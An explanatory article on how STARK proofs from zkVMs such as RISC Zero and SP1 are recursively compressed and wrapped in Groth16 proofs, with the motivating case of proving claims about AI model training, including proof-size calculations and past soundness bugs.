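# Wrapping STARK proofs inside pairing-based SNARKs, and what it means for proofs about AI training

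## Two kinds of proof that a computation was done correctly

A proof of computation is data that lets someone check that a program ran correctly and gave a certain result, without rerunning it. Cryptographers showed in the early 1990s that such proofs can exist. Working software came much later, mostly for blockchains, where thousands of computers would otherwise repeat every calculation.

Suppose an AI developer tells an inspector that it trained a particular model on a particular dataset with a stated amount of compute. The developer will not hand over the weights or the data, and the inspector lacks the resources to repeat the training. The developer is called the *prover* and the inspector the *verifier*. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) gives the general form of such a claim as F(x; w) = y, where F is the training program, x holds its public inputs, y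 is the public result, and w, the *witness*, contains the private data and weights.

The inspector sees neither the model nor the dataset, so the developer uses a *commitment* to fix which ones the claim is about. The developer adds some random bytes to each file, so that outsiders can't confirm a guess at its contents, then runs it through a hash function and publishes the result. The hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256), and nobody knows how to find two files with the same fingerprint. If the developer later swapped in another dataset, its fingerprint wouldn't match the published one. The developer's claim is now that they know a dataset and a set of weights that match the two fingerprints, and that running a specified program on the dataset for a specified number of operations produces those weights.

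*Cryptographic Security Model*, from RISC Zero, a company that makes proof software under the same name, describes two things that can go wrong with a proof of that claim. Someone who never ran the computation could make a fake proof that the verifier accepts, or someone could extract secrets from a genuine proof. A system is *sound* if the first is impossible, except with negligible probability, and *zero-knowledge* if the second is impossible.

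Soundness failures are hard to notice because a forged proof passes the same check as a genuine one. In September 2026, a forged withdrawal cost Payy, a blockchain protocol, about $1.9 million. Tan and colleagues report that Payy's own part of the proof code was correct and that the bug was in the proof system underneath it.

The training claim needs a slightly stronger property than plain soundness. There are so many possible datasets that *some* dataset and weights almost certainly fit any pair of fingerprints, so proving that they exist shows almost nothing. The developer has to prove that it knows them. Cryptographers call this property *knowledge soundness*, and define it by requiring that a witness could in principle be extracted from any prover who makes acceptable proofs.

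*Scalable, transparent, and post-quantum secure computational integrity* (Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues, 2018) illustrates zero knowledge with an example close to the inspector's problem. The paper's software lets the police prove that a presidential candidate's DNA profile is not in the forensic database, without disclosing any DNA information to anyone outside the police.

The last requirement is *succinctness*, which means that the proof should be short and checking it should take far less work than the computation did. In 1991, the computer scientist László Babai and colleagues wrote of this prospect that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers".

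### Proofs built from hash functions

To make a STARK proof, the prover first records the state of the computation after every step in a table, with one row per step and one column per register. *Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup*, by Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues, gives a simple example. The prover claims to know two secret numbers that start a sequence in which each later number is the product of the previous two, and which reaches a public value z after a given number of steps. All arithmetic takes place in a finite field, which here means keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime.

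With the prime 97 and the secret numbers 2 and 3, the sequence is 2, 3, 6, 18, 11, 4 (6 times 18 is 108, which is 11 modulo 97). Each row of the table holds two neighbouring terms: (2, 3), (3, 6), (6, 18), (18, 11), (11, 4). Two rules link each row to the next. The new first entry equals the old second entry, and the new second entry equals the product of both old entries modulo 97. The verifier knows these rules and that the final entry should be 4.

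Checking every row would amount to redoing the computation. Checking a few random rows would take little work, but it would almost surely miss a single false row among a billion, and one false row is enough to change the result. So the prover first encodes the table in a way that spreads out any error. For each column, it finds the polynomial of degree below T that passes through all T entries, then evaluates it at many more points, say 8T of them. Two different polynomials of degree below T agree at fewer than T points, so changing a single entry changes more than seven-eighths of the new values. This encoding is the Reed–Solomon error-correcting code, used here to make errors easy to detect rather than to repair them.

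Substituting the column polynomials into the rules gives a polynomial that is zero at a row's point exactly when the rules hold in that row. If it is zero at every row's point, it divides evenly by the polynomial that has just those zeros. If even one row breaks a rule, the division leaves a remainder, and no low-degree polynomial matches the quotient at more than a small share of the points. Checking the computation therefore reduces to checking that a list of values comes from a low-degree polynomial, which a protocol called FRI does. In FRI's simplest version, the prover splits the polynomial into its even and odd halves, combines them using a random multiplier into a polynomial of half the degree, and repeats this until only a constant is left. The verifier checks at a few positions that each round follows from the one before.

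This works only if the prover fixes the values before learning which ones the verifier will check. To do so, it builds a *Merkle tree*. It hashes every value, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The root commits the prover to the whole list. To open one value, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier uses these to recompute the root. In a tree of a million values, each opening takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A STARK opens dozens of positions in several such trees, and Ben-Sasson and colleagues note that these hashes make up most of the proof's size.

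When the prover and verifier interact live, the verifier receives the root and replies with random positions. A published proof has no verifier to reply, so the prover uses the *Fiat–Shamir* method and computes the positions by hashing everything it has sent so far. If the prover alters one value, the root changes, and so do the positions. The security argument assumes that the hash function behaves like a truly random one, an assumption nobody can prove for a real hash function.

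It also lets a cheater retry in private without limit. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, n attempts succeed with probability at most about p times n, according to eth-act's *Security Considerations*, a guide to proving Ethereum's transactions. Designers therefore make p extremely small and measure the work an attack takes in *bits of security*, where k bits means about 2^k operations. The guide estimates that the hardest Bitcoin block took about 2^97 hash evaluations, and it recommends 128 bits of security before Ethereum relies on such proofs.

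These steps don't yet hide the witness, because the opened values carry some information about the table. Ben-Sasson and colleagues fix this by letting the prover choose random polynomials of slightly higher degree that still pass through the true entries, so the few values the verifier opens look random. Their verifier needed less than 0.1 seconds even for a computation equivalent to 34 billion gates.

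### Proofs built from elliptic curves

The pairing-based family starts from equations. Nainwal, Kamble and Awathare (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs*, use the claim "I know an x for which x³ + x + 5 = 35". The prover breaks it into small steps, each with at most one multiplication:

- x · x = a
- a · x = b
- (b + x + 5) · 1 = 35

With the secret x = 3, the other private values are a = 9 and b = 27. These equations are also over a finite field, but a very large one. RISC Zero and its competitor SP1, made by the company Succinct, both use the elliptic curve BN254 for this kind of proof. The field's prime then has 254 bits, or 77 decimal digits, while the prime SP1 uses for its STARKs has ten digits.

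The next step resembles the one in a STARK. The prover builds three polynomials, A, B and C, whose values at chosen points are the left factors, the right factors and the results of the equations. All the equations hold exactly when A · B − C is divisible by Z, the polynomial that is zero at those points, meaning that A · B − C = H · Z for some polynomial H.

A STARK verifier checks a proof at many positions that anyone can compute, whereas a pairing-based SNARK verifier checks it at a single position t that nobody knows. Elliptic curves make this possible. Points on such a curve can be added, and adding a point G to itself a times gives the point aG. Recovering a from aG is the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible for ordinary computers when the curve is large. A one-time trusted setup publishes the powers of t only as multiples of G, then destroys t. The prover can combine these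 points to compute its polynomials' values at t, also as multiples of G, without learning t.

Addition alone cannot check the product A · B, so a *pairing* is also needed. A pairing is a map e that takes a point from each of two groups and satisfies e(aG, bH) = e(G, H)^(ab), where H now stands for a point in the second group. In effect, it multiplies two hidden numbers once, which is all the equation needs.

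Groth's *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* introduced Groth16, the most compact system of this kind in wide use. A Groth16 proof is three curve points, and the verifier checks one equation with three pairings, however long the computation was. On the BN254 curve, the three points take 256 bytes, or 128 compressed. Succinct's *Proof Types* lists SP1's proofs as about 260 bytes with Groth16 and about 868 bytes with PLONK, the other main system. PLONK relies on a pairing-based commitment scheme called KZG.

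### How the two compare

The table draws on IPTF, an Ethereum group that publishes privacy guidance for institutions, and on a textbook chapter, 0xparti's *Choosing a SNARK*.

| | STARK | Pairing-based SNARK |
|---|---|---|
| Proof size | roughly 50 to 200 kilobytes, sometimes more | roughly 130 to 900 bytes |
| Verification work | many hashes; grows slowly with the length of the computation | 3 pairings for Groth16, about 10 for PLONK with KZG |
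| Trusted setup | none | one per circuit for Groth16; one reusable setup for PLONK with KZG |
| Hardness assumption | nobody can find collisions in the hash function | discrete logarithms and related pairing problems are hard |
| Quantum resistance | yes, though parameters may have to grow | no |

The last row follows from the one above it. Shor's algorithm would let a large quantum computer solve discrete logarithms, and no comparable shortcut exists for finding collisions in hash functions. The STARK column looks better on everything except size and verification cost, and a verifier with an ordinary computer and a network connection can easily handle 200 kilobytes. A working STARK system may still rely on an assumption from the other column. According to Succinct's *Security Model*, the part of SP1's STARKs that checks the program's memory also assumes that discrete logarithms are hard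 on a particular elliptic curve. The "yes" in the last row therefore does not apply to SP1's STARKs.

### Virtual machines that prove ordinary programs

Both families need the computation in algebraic form, and for years programmers had to write that form by hand. They used special languages such as Circom to describe each computation as an *arithmetic circuit*, a network of additions and multiplications. This takes expertise, and mistakes are easy to make. If a programmer forgets one constraint, the proof system still produces valid proofs, but they prove a weaker statement than intended. A complete training procedure, with its data loading, batching and optimiser, would be tedious to write this way, and every change to it would mean changing the circuit.

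A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or *zkVM*, moves that work to the people who build the proof system. They write one circuit that describes a processor, usually one with the open RISC-V instruction set, and the machine can then prove any program compiled for it. In the process Tan and colleagues describe, a standard compiler first turns an ordinary program, the *guest*, into a binary of RISC-V instructions. The guest is almost always written in Rust. The zkVM runs the binary and records every instruction and memory access, and the prover turns this record into a proof. The verifier needs only the proof, the public inputs and outputs, and an identifier of the binary.

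That identifier ties the proof to the compiled binary, not the source code, so an inspector who has read the source still needs to know that the binary was compiled from it. The convenience also makes proving slower. The proving work grows with the number of instructions the guest executes, and zkVM builders reduce it by adding dedicated circuits for heavy operations such as hashing. Programmers have mostly accepted this tradeoff. *vApps* (2025), which proposes a framework for blockchain applications, lists SP1, RISC Zero, OpenVM and Jolt as zkVMs that take Rust programs. Ordinary languages also appeal to developers outside blockchain companies. *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (Potts, 2026) announced a Microsoft Research system that supports standard programming languages and is quantum-resistant.

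A processor's record of its steps is already a table with fixed rules from row to row, so it suits a STARK well. But STARKs are expensive to verify on the Ethereum blockchain, where users pay a fee, measured in units called gas, for every byte they submit and every operation they trigger. 0xparti estimates that a 50-kilobyte STARK costs over a million gas to submit and check, compared with less than 200,000 for a Groth16 proof. Succinct gives a figure of about 270,000 for SP1's Groth16 proofs. RISC Zero says in *Trusted Setup Ceremony* that it ran a setup ceremony to get its proofs into "limited-memory environments like blockchains".

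RISC Zero and SP1 therefore prove a program's run with a STARK, the *inner proof*, and then make a small pairing-based proof, the *wrapper*, that the inner proof passed its check. The final verifier receives only the wrapper, which takes little compute to check but depends on the security of pairings over BN254, an assumption the inner proof does not need.

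## How a zkVM reduces a long computation to one STARK proof

A prover that makes a single STARK proof of a whole run has to keep the entire encoded table in memory. Each cycle, or step of the virtual processor, fills one row of the table. RISC Zero (2023) measured memory use on Apple laptops and found that a run of about 32,000 cycles needed 234 MB and a run of about two million needed 15 GB. At that rate, a billion cycles would need about 7 terabytes, and a 3 GHz processor runs that many in a third of a second. RISC Zero and SP1 therefore cut a run into pieces, prove each piece separately, and merge the proofs by *recursion*, proving that other proofs passed their checks.

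### Segments, lift and join

RISC Zero's *Recursive Proving* describes how the software first executes a guest program without proving anything and splits the run into *segments*. Each segment starts in the state where the previous one stopped. With segments of 2^20 cycles (about a million), a run of about eight million cycles has eight segments.

The prover then makes a STARK proof for each segment. Each proof supports the claim that the processor started from a machine state with one given hash and reached a state with another. The proofs don't depend on each other, so eight machines can make them at the same time. In RISC Zero's 2023 measurements, each proof was 273 kB. A verifier could already check the whole computation by downloading all eight proofs (2.2 MB), checking each one, and confirming that each segment ends in the state where the next begins.

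Two further programs, *lift* and *join*, move that work to the prover. Lift runs the STARK verifier on one segment proof, and the prover makes a new STARK proof that the verifier accepted. The new proof has the same number of rows and columns, and so the same size, however long the segment was. Segments vary in length (the last one is usually shorter), and the verifier's steps vary with them, so RISC Zero has a separate lift program for each permitted length. The software documentation in *Module recursion* gives lift_20 as an example. The fixed size also helps privacy. RISC Zero notes that recursion proofs reveal nothing about how long the program ran.

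Join turns two of these recursion proofs, for neighbouring stretches of the run, into one proof for the combined stretch. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh, 2026) says a merging step of this kind must enforce that both proofs pass, that the first stretch ends in the state where the second begins, and that the new claim runs from the start of the first to the end of the second. The output has the same form as the inputs, so the prover can join it again. Eight proofs become four, then two, then one. A thousand segments would take 999 joins but only ten levels, and all joins on one level can run in parallel.

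The result is one STARK proof of about 200 kB that covers the whole run. If the guest assumed another proof's result, a program called *resolve* checks that proof and removes the assumption from the claim. One more recursion step, identity_p254, only switches the hash function to suit the Groth16 wrapper.

### Why recursion has its own circuit

In principle, a programmer could compile the STARK verifier as an ordinary guest program and prove its run on the RISC-V circuit, but hashing would take too many cycles. Checking the proof of a million-cycle segment means recomputing roughly 5,000 hashes, as a calculation below shows. In benchmarks from Starknet's *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems* (2025), a guest program on RISC Zero used about 4,700 cycles per SHA-256 hash. At that rate, checking one segment proof would take more than 20 million cycles, which fill over twenty new segments, and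 each of those would need checking in turn. RISC Zero's dedicated SHA-256 circuit reduced this to about 770 cycles per hash, but one segment would still turn into three or four, so the number of proofs would grow with every round.

Lift and join therefore run on a second STARK circuit, the recursion circuit. According to RISC Zero, it uses the same proof system as the RISC-V circuit but has fewer columns and an instruction set optimised for cryptography. It also uses a different hash function, Poseidon2, which consists of additions and multiplications in the proof's own field. Poseidon2 therefore takes many fewer rows to express than SHA-256, which rearranges individual bits.

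The circuit can be simple because the verifier's steps are known in advance. A RISC-V circuit has to allow for any instruction at any step, and for a program that overwrites its memory. According to Plonky3, an open-source toolkit for building STARKs, fixing the program mainly saves the overhead of arbitrary control flow, but the circuit can then prove only the programs it supports, on inputs of a set size. StarkWare, the company behind Starknet, also switched to a fixed circuit. It used to run its verifier as a program in Cairo, its general-purpose language, and StarkWare's *Minutes to Seconds* explains that this overhead became substantial when the prover had to repeat the verification many times.

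Several programs can run on the recursion circuit, so a proof also has to establish which one ran. Otherwise a cheater could write a recursion program that accepts anything. RISC Zero puts the identifiers of the permitted programs in a Merkle tree, and a short path in the tree shows that a given program is one of them.

### The same steps in SP1

SP1 calls its pieces *shards*. The proofs of all the shards together form a *core proof*, which is SP1's default output. Succinct's *Recursion* describes the steps that turn it into a single *compressed proof*, and they match RISC Zero's closely:

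| What happens | RISC Zero | SP1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut up the run | segments | shards |
| Prove each piece | segment proofs | core proof |
| Bring the proofs into one form | lift | normalize |
| Merge them | join, two at a time | compress, typically three or four at a time |
| Prepare for the wrapper | identity_p254 | shrink |

RISC Zero segments vary only in length, while an SP1 shard consists of several tables for different kinds of operation, and which tables it has depends on what the program did in that stretch. The normalize step converts the proofs of these varied shards into a single kind of proof, so the compress step only has to handle that kind.

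SP1 also connects the pieces differently. In RISC Zero, the hash of the machine's state covers its memory, so matching hashes show that nothing changed between segments. SP1 instead uses a *multiset hash*, a fingerprint of an unordered collection. It maps each value passed between shards to a point on an elliptic curve, adds the point when a shard writes the value, subtracts it when a shard reads the value, and checks that the points cancel out. This memory check makes the security of SP1's STARKs depend on the hardness of the discrete logarithm problem.

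The current version of SP1, called Hypercube, has also switched from one-variable polynomials, which RISC Zero uses, to polynomials in many variables with degree at most one in each variable. It commits to them with a scheme called Basefold. Basefold still relies on repeated folding and Merkle trees, so the following account of proof size applies in outline, but the exact numbers differ.

### Where the kilobytes come from

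A STARK proof consists mostly of the answers to *queries*, the random positions at which the verifier checks the prover's lists of values. Its size is roughly

size ≈ number of queries × (opened row + Merkle paths + folding rounds)

With the settings in RISC Zero's *risc0_zkp* (2025), the encoding makes each column four times longer and the verifier makes 50 queries. A table with 2^18 rows and 160 columns, plausible figures for a recursion circuit, has 2^20 rows after encoding.

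For each query, the prover opens one row, which consists of one value from every column and 16 values for the quotient polynomial. These 176 values take 704 bytes at 4 bytes each. *RISC Zero zkVM* (Bruestle and Gafni, 2023) describes four Merkle trees for this data, so each query also needs four paths. A full path would have 20 hashes, but the 50 paths in each tree overlap near the root, so the proof includes one whole layer of the tree and each path stops there. If that layer has 32 hashes, 15 remain per path.

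The folding rounds belong to FRI. Its simplest form halves the polynomial's degree in each round, while RISC Zero's version divides it by 16. The prover sorts the terms of the polynomial by the remainder of their exponent modulo 16:

f(x) = f₀(x¹⁶) + x · f₁(x¹⁶) + … + x¹⁵ · f₁₅(x¹⁶)

Each of the sixteen parts has a sixteenth of the original degree. The prover combines them with powers of a random multiplier α into a new polynomial, f₀ + α · f₁ + … + α¹⁵ · f₁₅, and commits to its values in a smaller Merkle tree. The verifier needs 16 values of the old polynomial to check one value of the new one. Each of those 16 values takes 16 bytes, because α comes from a larger field. RISC Zero's *About the FRI Protocol* says that the rounds continue until the degree is at most 255, and then the prover sends the coefficients. A starting degree bound of 2^18 therefore takes three rounds, falling to 2^14,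 2^10 and then 2^6.

| Contents of the proof for each query | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Opened row: 176 values of 4 bytes | 704 |
| Paths in the four main trees: 4 × 15 hashes of 32 bytes | 1,920 |
| Values in three folding rounds: 3 × 16 values of 16 bytes | 768 |
| Paths in the folding trees: 11 + 7 + 3 hashes of 32 bytes | 672 |
| Total | 4,064 |

Fifty queries take up 203 kB, nearly two-thirds of which is hashes. The stored tree layers and the last polynomial add 8 kB, for a total of 211 kB. The actual size in Starknet's benchmarks is 223 kB. The formula leaves out the values of the columns at one extra random point, which probably make up most of the difference.

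With folding by 16, the folding part of a query takes 1,440 bytes, compared with 3,360 for halving. Each round opens 16 values instead of two, but there are three rounds instead of ten, and each round needs its own Merkle path.

The formula also predicts how the proof size grows. Doubling the number of rows makes every path one hash longer, which adds 11 kB with seven trees and 50 queries, plus a little for the last polynomial. Some doublings also require another folding round. RISC Zero's 2023 measurements follow this pattern closely. From 32,000 to two million cycles, the proof grew from 201 to 298 kB, and most doublings added 12 or 13 kB. The proof grew by 23 kB from 2^16 to 2^17 cycles, where folding by 16 goes from two rounds to three, and by 25 kB from 2^20 to 2^21, where it goes from three to four.

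### Why more recursion does not help

A prover can't shrink a proof to a few kilobytes just by repeating recursion. Each round produces a smaller proof only if checking the previous proof takes fewer rows than the table that proof was generated from, and the savings run out quickly.

Suppose the recursion circuit uses 30 rows for each hash in a Merkle path, including a share of all the other arithmetic. We start with a very long segment of 2^24 rows and, for simplicity, the same 160 columns. By the formula, its proof is 303 kB and has 6,400 hashes in its paths. Checking them takes 192,000 rows, which the prover pads to the next power of two, 2^18. The proof of that table is 211 kB and has 4,050 hashes in its paths, so checking it takes 121,500 rows, padded to 2^17. The next proof is 200 kB and has 3,700 hashes. Checking it takes 111,000 rows, which the prover again pads to 2^17, so every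 later proof is also 200 kB.

The first round cut the number of rows by a factor of 64, but the proof shrank by less than a third. Proof size depends on the logarithm of the number of rows, and the proof still needs 50 queries however short the table is. Even a table of 8,192 rows, the smallest that RISC Zero's software allows, would give a proof of about 144 kB. Instead of searching for the fixed point, RISC Zero uses the same number of rows for all its recursion programs, so every lift and every join produces a proof of the same size.

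A designer can get below this floor only by changing the proof system's settings or the proof system itself. A longer encoding makes each query more likely to catch a cheater, so fewer queries are needed, but the prover has to do more work. Newer protocols such as WHIR need less data for the same check.

### Measured sizes and times

*vApps* measured both kinds of SP1 proof for two Ethereum blocks, using an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card:

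| | Small block | Large block |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 41.5 million | 278.2 million |
| Core proof | 58.9 MB in 14 s | 346 MB in 89 s |
| Compressed proof | 1.5 MB in 30 s | 1.5 MB in 146 s |

The paper's text gives the compression as up to 300 times, but the figures in its table work out to 231 times for the large block and 39 times for the small one. The ratio depends mainly on the length of the run, because the core proof grows with the run and the compressed proof does not. At the large block's rate, a run of a trillion cycles would have a core proof of over a terabyte, but its compressed proof would still be 1.5 MB. Recursion added 16 seconds of proving time for the small block, more than doubling the total, and 57 seconds for the large one.

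Starknet's benchmarks from July 2025 show that proof size stays constant over a wider range of run lengths. They ran on a 24-core AMD server processor without a graphics card, and the guest program hashed 32 bytes repeatedly. Between the shortest and longest runs, the cycle count grew more than 3,000-fold, from under 50,000 to over 150 million. RISC Zero's proofs stayed at 223 kB and took at most 24 milliseconds to verify. SP1's compressed proofs stayed at 1,316 kB and took about a tenth of a second to verify. Proving the longest run took almost two and a half hours with RISC Zero and 28 minutes with SP1.

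SP1's settings may explain part of the gap in size. For SP1 Turbo, the generation before Hypercube, Succinct gives the number of queries as 100 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the encoding's expansion factor. Under this rule, an encoding that doubles the length of each column needs 100 queries, while RISC Zero's fourfold encoding would need 50. Each SP1 query may also have to open rows in several tables.

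Core proofs have become smaller recently. *PP-Mark* (2026), which proves that AI-generated content carries a particular watermark, first used SP1 version 5 and got core proofs of 12 to 66 MB, growing roughly in proportion to the workload. With SP1 version 6.3.1, the core proof for one workload shrank from 41 MB to 2.8 MB. The paper's new version also changed its own code, so not all of the reduction is due to SP1.

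Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh point out that the last drop in proof size, to a few hundred bytes, comes from switching to a pairing-based SNARK rather than from combining more proofs.

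## How a STARK proof is checked inside a Groth16 proof

The wrapper replaces the last STARK proof with three points on the curve BN254, which show that the prover knows a STARK proof the ordinary verifier would accept. In principle the prover could skip the STARK and prove the whole run with Groth16. *zkBridge* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early wrapper, explains that the project's circuits were too large for a Groth16 prover. The STARK verifier is a much smaller program, and recursion keeps it the same size for every run.

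RISC Zero wraps a proof in three steps. The prover makes another STARK proof with a different hash function, computes a solution to a system of equations that expresses the STARK verifier, and makes a Groth16 proof that it has a solution.

### Switching the hash function

Groth16 can only prove equations modulo one prime, which the curve determines. On BN254, the relevant group has r points, where r is a 254-bit prime, and adding r copies of any point gives the group's zero element. Multiplying a point by k or by k + r therefore gives the same result, and the numbers modulo r form the curve's *scalar field*. RISC Zero and SP1 use 31-bit primes for their STARKs because ordinary processors handle small numbers quickly.

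Suppose equations modulo r must express a multiplication modulo a 31-bit prime p. The product of two 31-bit numbers a and b is far smaller than r, so reducing it modulo r leaves it unchanged. The prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder c, and one equation checks that ab = qp + c. The circuit must also check that q and c are small, since otherwise a cheating prover could pick a wrong remainder and solve for a quotient that satisfies the equation modulo r. The simplest way is to split q and c into bits and use one equation for each bit.

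Hashing requires many equations because of these range checks. According to Succinct, SP1's version of Poseidon2 works on 16 numbers at once, with 8 rounds that cube all of them and 20 rounds that cube only one, for a total of 148 cubes. A cube has up to 93 bits, so its quotient and remainder have about 93 bits in total, which take about 93 equations to check. The multiplications take two more, so each cube takes about 95 equations and each hash about 14,000.

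The original Poseidon function, defined directly over BN254's scalar field, needs no range checks. Its usual form works on three numbers, with 8 rounds that raise all three to the fifth power and 57 rounds that raise only one. That makes 81 fifth powers, each requiring three multiplications, for a total of 243 equations.

The proof of a recursion table has about 4,050 hashes in its Merkle paths, by the calculation in the previous section. Checking them would take roughly 57 million equations with the small-field hash and one million with the BN254 hash. RISC Zero's trusted setup has room for about 8.4 million equations in total, so only the BN254 version fits.

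The recursion program identity_p254 switches the hash from Poseidon2 to Poseidon254, the BN254 version. It checks a STARK proof that uses Poseidon2, which takes little computation on the recursion circuit, and the prover builds the Merkle trees of the resulting STARK with Poseidon254. The claim stays the same, hence the name "identity". The values in the table remain 31-bit numbers, so the Groth16 circuit still needs some range checks, but no longer for every step of every hash. SP1 makes a similar switch. Its source code, in docs.rs' *sp1-prover 6.2.0*, has a separate "outer" type of STARK proof for this stage and converts values to BN254's scalar field.

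### Writing the STARK verifier as equations

Groth16 takes its equations in a format called a *rank-1 constraint system*, or R1CS. As zkSecurity's *Groth16, Intuitively* explains, an R1CS has one long list of numbers, a, which starts with the number 1, continues with the public inputs, and ends with the private values. Each constraint multiplies two weighted sums of the list and compares the product with a third:

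(Σ uᵢaᵢ) · (Σ vᵢaᵢ) = Σ wᵢaᵢ

The weights u, v and w are fixed and describe the circuit. The earlier example, x³ + x + 5 = 35, has the list (1, 35, 3, 9, 27), where 35 is public and the last three numbers are x, x² and x³. Its final constraint, (x³ + x + 5) · 1 = 35, has the weights u = (5, 0, 1, 0, 1), v = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and w = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The weights encode additions and multiplications by constants, so the size of an R1CS depends almost entirely on the number of multiplications between unknown numbers.

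One level of a Merkle path shows how a verifier's step becomes constraints. The verifier has the current hash c and its neighbour s, and a bit b of the queried position determines which of them goes on the left. Two constraints handle the choice:

- b · (b − 1) = 0, so b is 0 or 1
- b · (s − c) = left − c, so the left input is c if b is 0 and s if b is 1

The right input is c + s − left, which needs no constraint. Hashing the two inputs takes another 243 constraints, so the level needs 245 in total. The circuit must also recompute the Fiat–Shamir challenges, check the rules of the table at a random point, and check every folding round. Its witness is the inner proof and every intermediate value in these calculations.

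An R1CS can't loop a variable number of times, so the programmer must fix the number of queries, the lengths of the paths and the number of folding rounds in advance. Herodotus' *Stwo Gnark Verifier*, a circuit for checking proofs from StarkWare's newer prover Stwo, reads these settings from a "shape" file before it builds the constraints, so a proof with a different number of queries needs a different circuit.

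In *zkBridge*, the inner proofs were also hash-based and were about 210 kB. The circuit that checked them had 12 million gates when the inner proof covered one digital signature and 14 million when it covered 128.

RISC Zero wrote its circuit in Circom, so this step again carries the risk of a forgotten constraint. Such an error could let Groth16 accept an inner proof that the real STARK verifier would reject. In *Trusted Setup Security*, RISC Zero says it addressed this risk with internal reviews and external audits, and it has published the source code.

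### The Groth16 equation

The verifier of the wrapped proof never sees the inner proof or the millions of constraints. It checks one equation:

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(L, γ) · e(C, δ)

| Symbol | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| e | the pairing | the curve BN254 |
| A, B, C | the proof | the prover |
| α, β, γ, δ | fixed curve points | the verification key |
| L | the public inputs, combined into one point | the verifier computes it |

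The verifier computes L = K₀ + x₁K₁ + x₂K₂ + …, where x₁, x₂, … are the public inputs and the points K₀, K₁, K₂, … are also in the verification key. A and C take 64 bytes each and B takes 128, so an uncompressed proof is 256 bytes.

To see why the equation works, read each symbol as the number hidden in its point. A pairing multiplies hidden numbers, and multiplying two pairings adds their products, so the check becomes

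AB = αβ + Lγ + Cδ

The three polynomials that the prover builds from the constraints are here called U, V and W, to keep them apart from the proof points. As before, a valid witness gives U · V = W + H · Z at the secret position t. The prover sets A = α + U and B = β + V. Multiplying them gives

(α + U)(β + V) = αβ + (βU + αV + W) + H · Z

The first term in the check is αβ. The bracket is a sum over the entries of the list a. The terms for the public entries make up Lγ, and those for the private entries, together with H · Z, make up Cδ. If the witness breaks even one constraint, no polynomial H fits and the prover can't compute a suitable C.

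The four constants prevent other kinds of cheating. The setup publishes the terms of the bracket only as finished combinations, βuᵢ + αvᵢ + wᵢ for each entry i, so a prover who used one witness in A and another in B couldn't build a matching C. The setup also divides the combinations by γ for public entries and by δ for private ones, which stops the prover from using C to change the public inputs. An honest prover also adds random multiples of δ to A and B and corrects C to match, which hides the witness and gives SP1's wrapped proofs a zero-knowledge property that its STARKs lack.

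### What the public inputs pin down

A valid wrapped proof is of little use unless the verifier knows which program ran and what it returned, so one public input of RISC Zero's wrapper carries the hash of the claim, which covers the guest program's identifier and its output. Another carries the *control root*, which *Module recursion* defines as the root of the Merkle tree of permitted recursion programs. The verifier checks that this root matches the one it expects. RISC Zero could have built the root into the circuit instead, but then every change to lift or join would have required a new trusted setup.

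SP1's Groth16 proof has five public inputs, according to *sp1_verifier/proof.rs* on docs.rs. Succinct says its verifier checks four of them: the guest program's key, the exit code, the public outputs and the root of the permitted recursion keys. The fifth is a nonce, an optional number that distinguishes one proof from another.

If the verifier doesn't check the recursion root, a prover can get a false claim accepted. In a review of Succinct's code, Code4rena (2025), which organises audits by independent researchers, reported that two of SP1's verification functions checked the program key and the public outputs but never compared the recursion root with the trusted one. A prover could therefore have put a recursion program that accepts anything into its own tree and wrapped the result. The Groth16 equation would have held because the prover would have known an inner proof that was valid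 under the false root.

### The trusted setup

Only the verification key connects the proof's three curve points to the statement that a STARK passed its check. A two-phase ceremony produces this key. The first phase, often called Powers of Tau, produces the hidden powers of t, which any circuit can use. The second computes the combinations βuᵢ + αvᵢ + wᵢ, which contain the weights of one particular circuit. Adding or removing even one constraint therefore requires repeating the second phase to produce new combinations and a new verification key.

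In the second phase, each contributor receives δ from the one before, multiplies it by a random number, divides the private combinations by that number, and then deletes the number. The final δ contains every contributor's number as a factor. Someone who knew all of these numbers could forge proofs, so the ceremony is safe if at least one contributor deleted theirs. Anyone can check the contributors' arithmetic, but not whether they deleted their numbers.

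Skipping the second phase is worse than running it with dishonest contributors. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two blockchain applications that skipped it. Both used snarkjs, which starts with γ and δ equal and relies on the first contribution to make them different. With γ = δ, the last two pairings combine into e(L + C, γ), so an attacker can satisfy the equation for any public inputs by choosing A = α, B = β and C = −L. In 2026, an attacker took 2.9 ETH from Veil, one of the applications. White-hat hackers drained about $1.5 million from the other, a lottery called Foom, to keep it from thieves.

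RISC Zero and Succinct both ran proper second phases on top of existing public first phases, but at very different scales. RISC Zero's received 238 contributions, according to Campos-Araoz and Zerrell's *Verifying RISC Zero’s Trusted Setup Ceremony*. Contributors could post an attestation on their own GitHub accounts, which RISC Zero couldn't fake. Anyone whose computer has enough memory can also recompile the circuit, compare its hash with the published one, and use snarkjs to check the whole transcript against the circuit.

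Succinct's ceremony for SP1 version 6.1.0 had 18 contributors. Six worked for Succinct and twelve for seven other companies, including Coinbase and Polygon. The coordinator gave each participant an upload link, and Succinct estimates that a contribution took 10 to 20 minutes on a computer with at least 16 GB of memory. One honest participant is enough to make either ceremony secure, but an outsider has more reason to expect one among the other ceremony's 238 contributions than among 18 people admitted by the coordinator. Succinct acknowledges that its Groth16 setup requires more trust and encourages users who are uncomfortable with it to choose PLONK.

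Changing the circuit means repeating its trusted setup ceremony. For example, the blockchain project Citrea uses a modified version of RISC Zero's verifier circuit, and Citrea's *Trusted Setup Verification* gives separate ceremony files for it.

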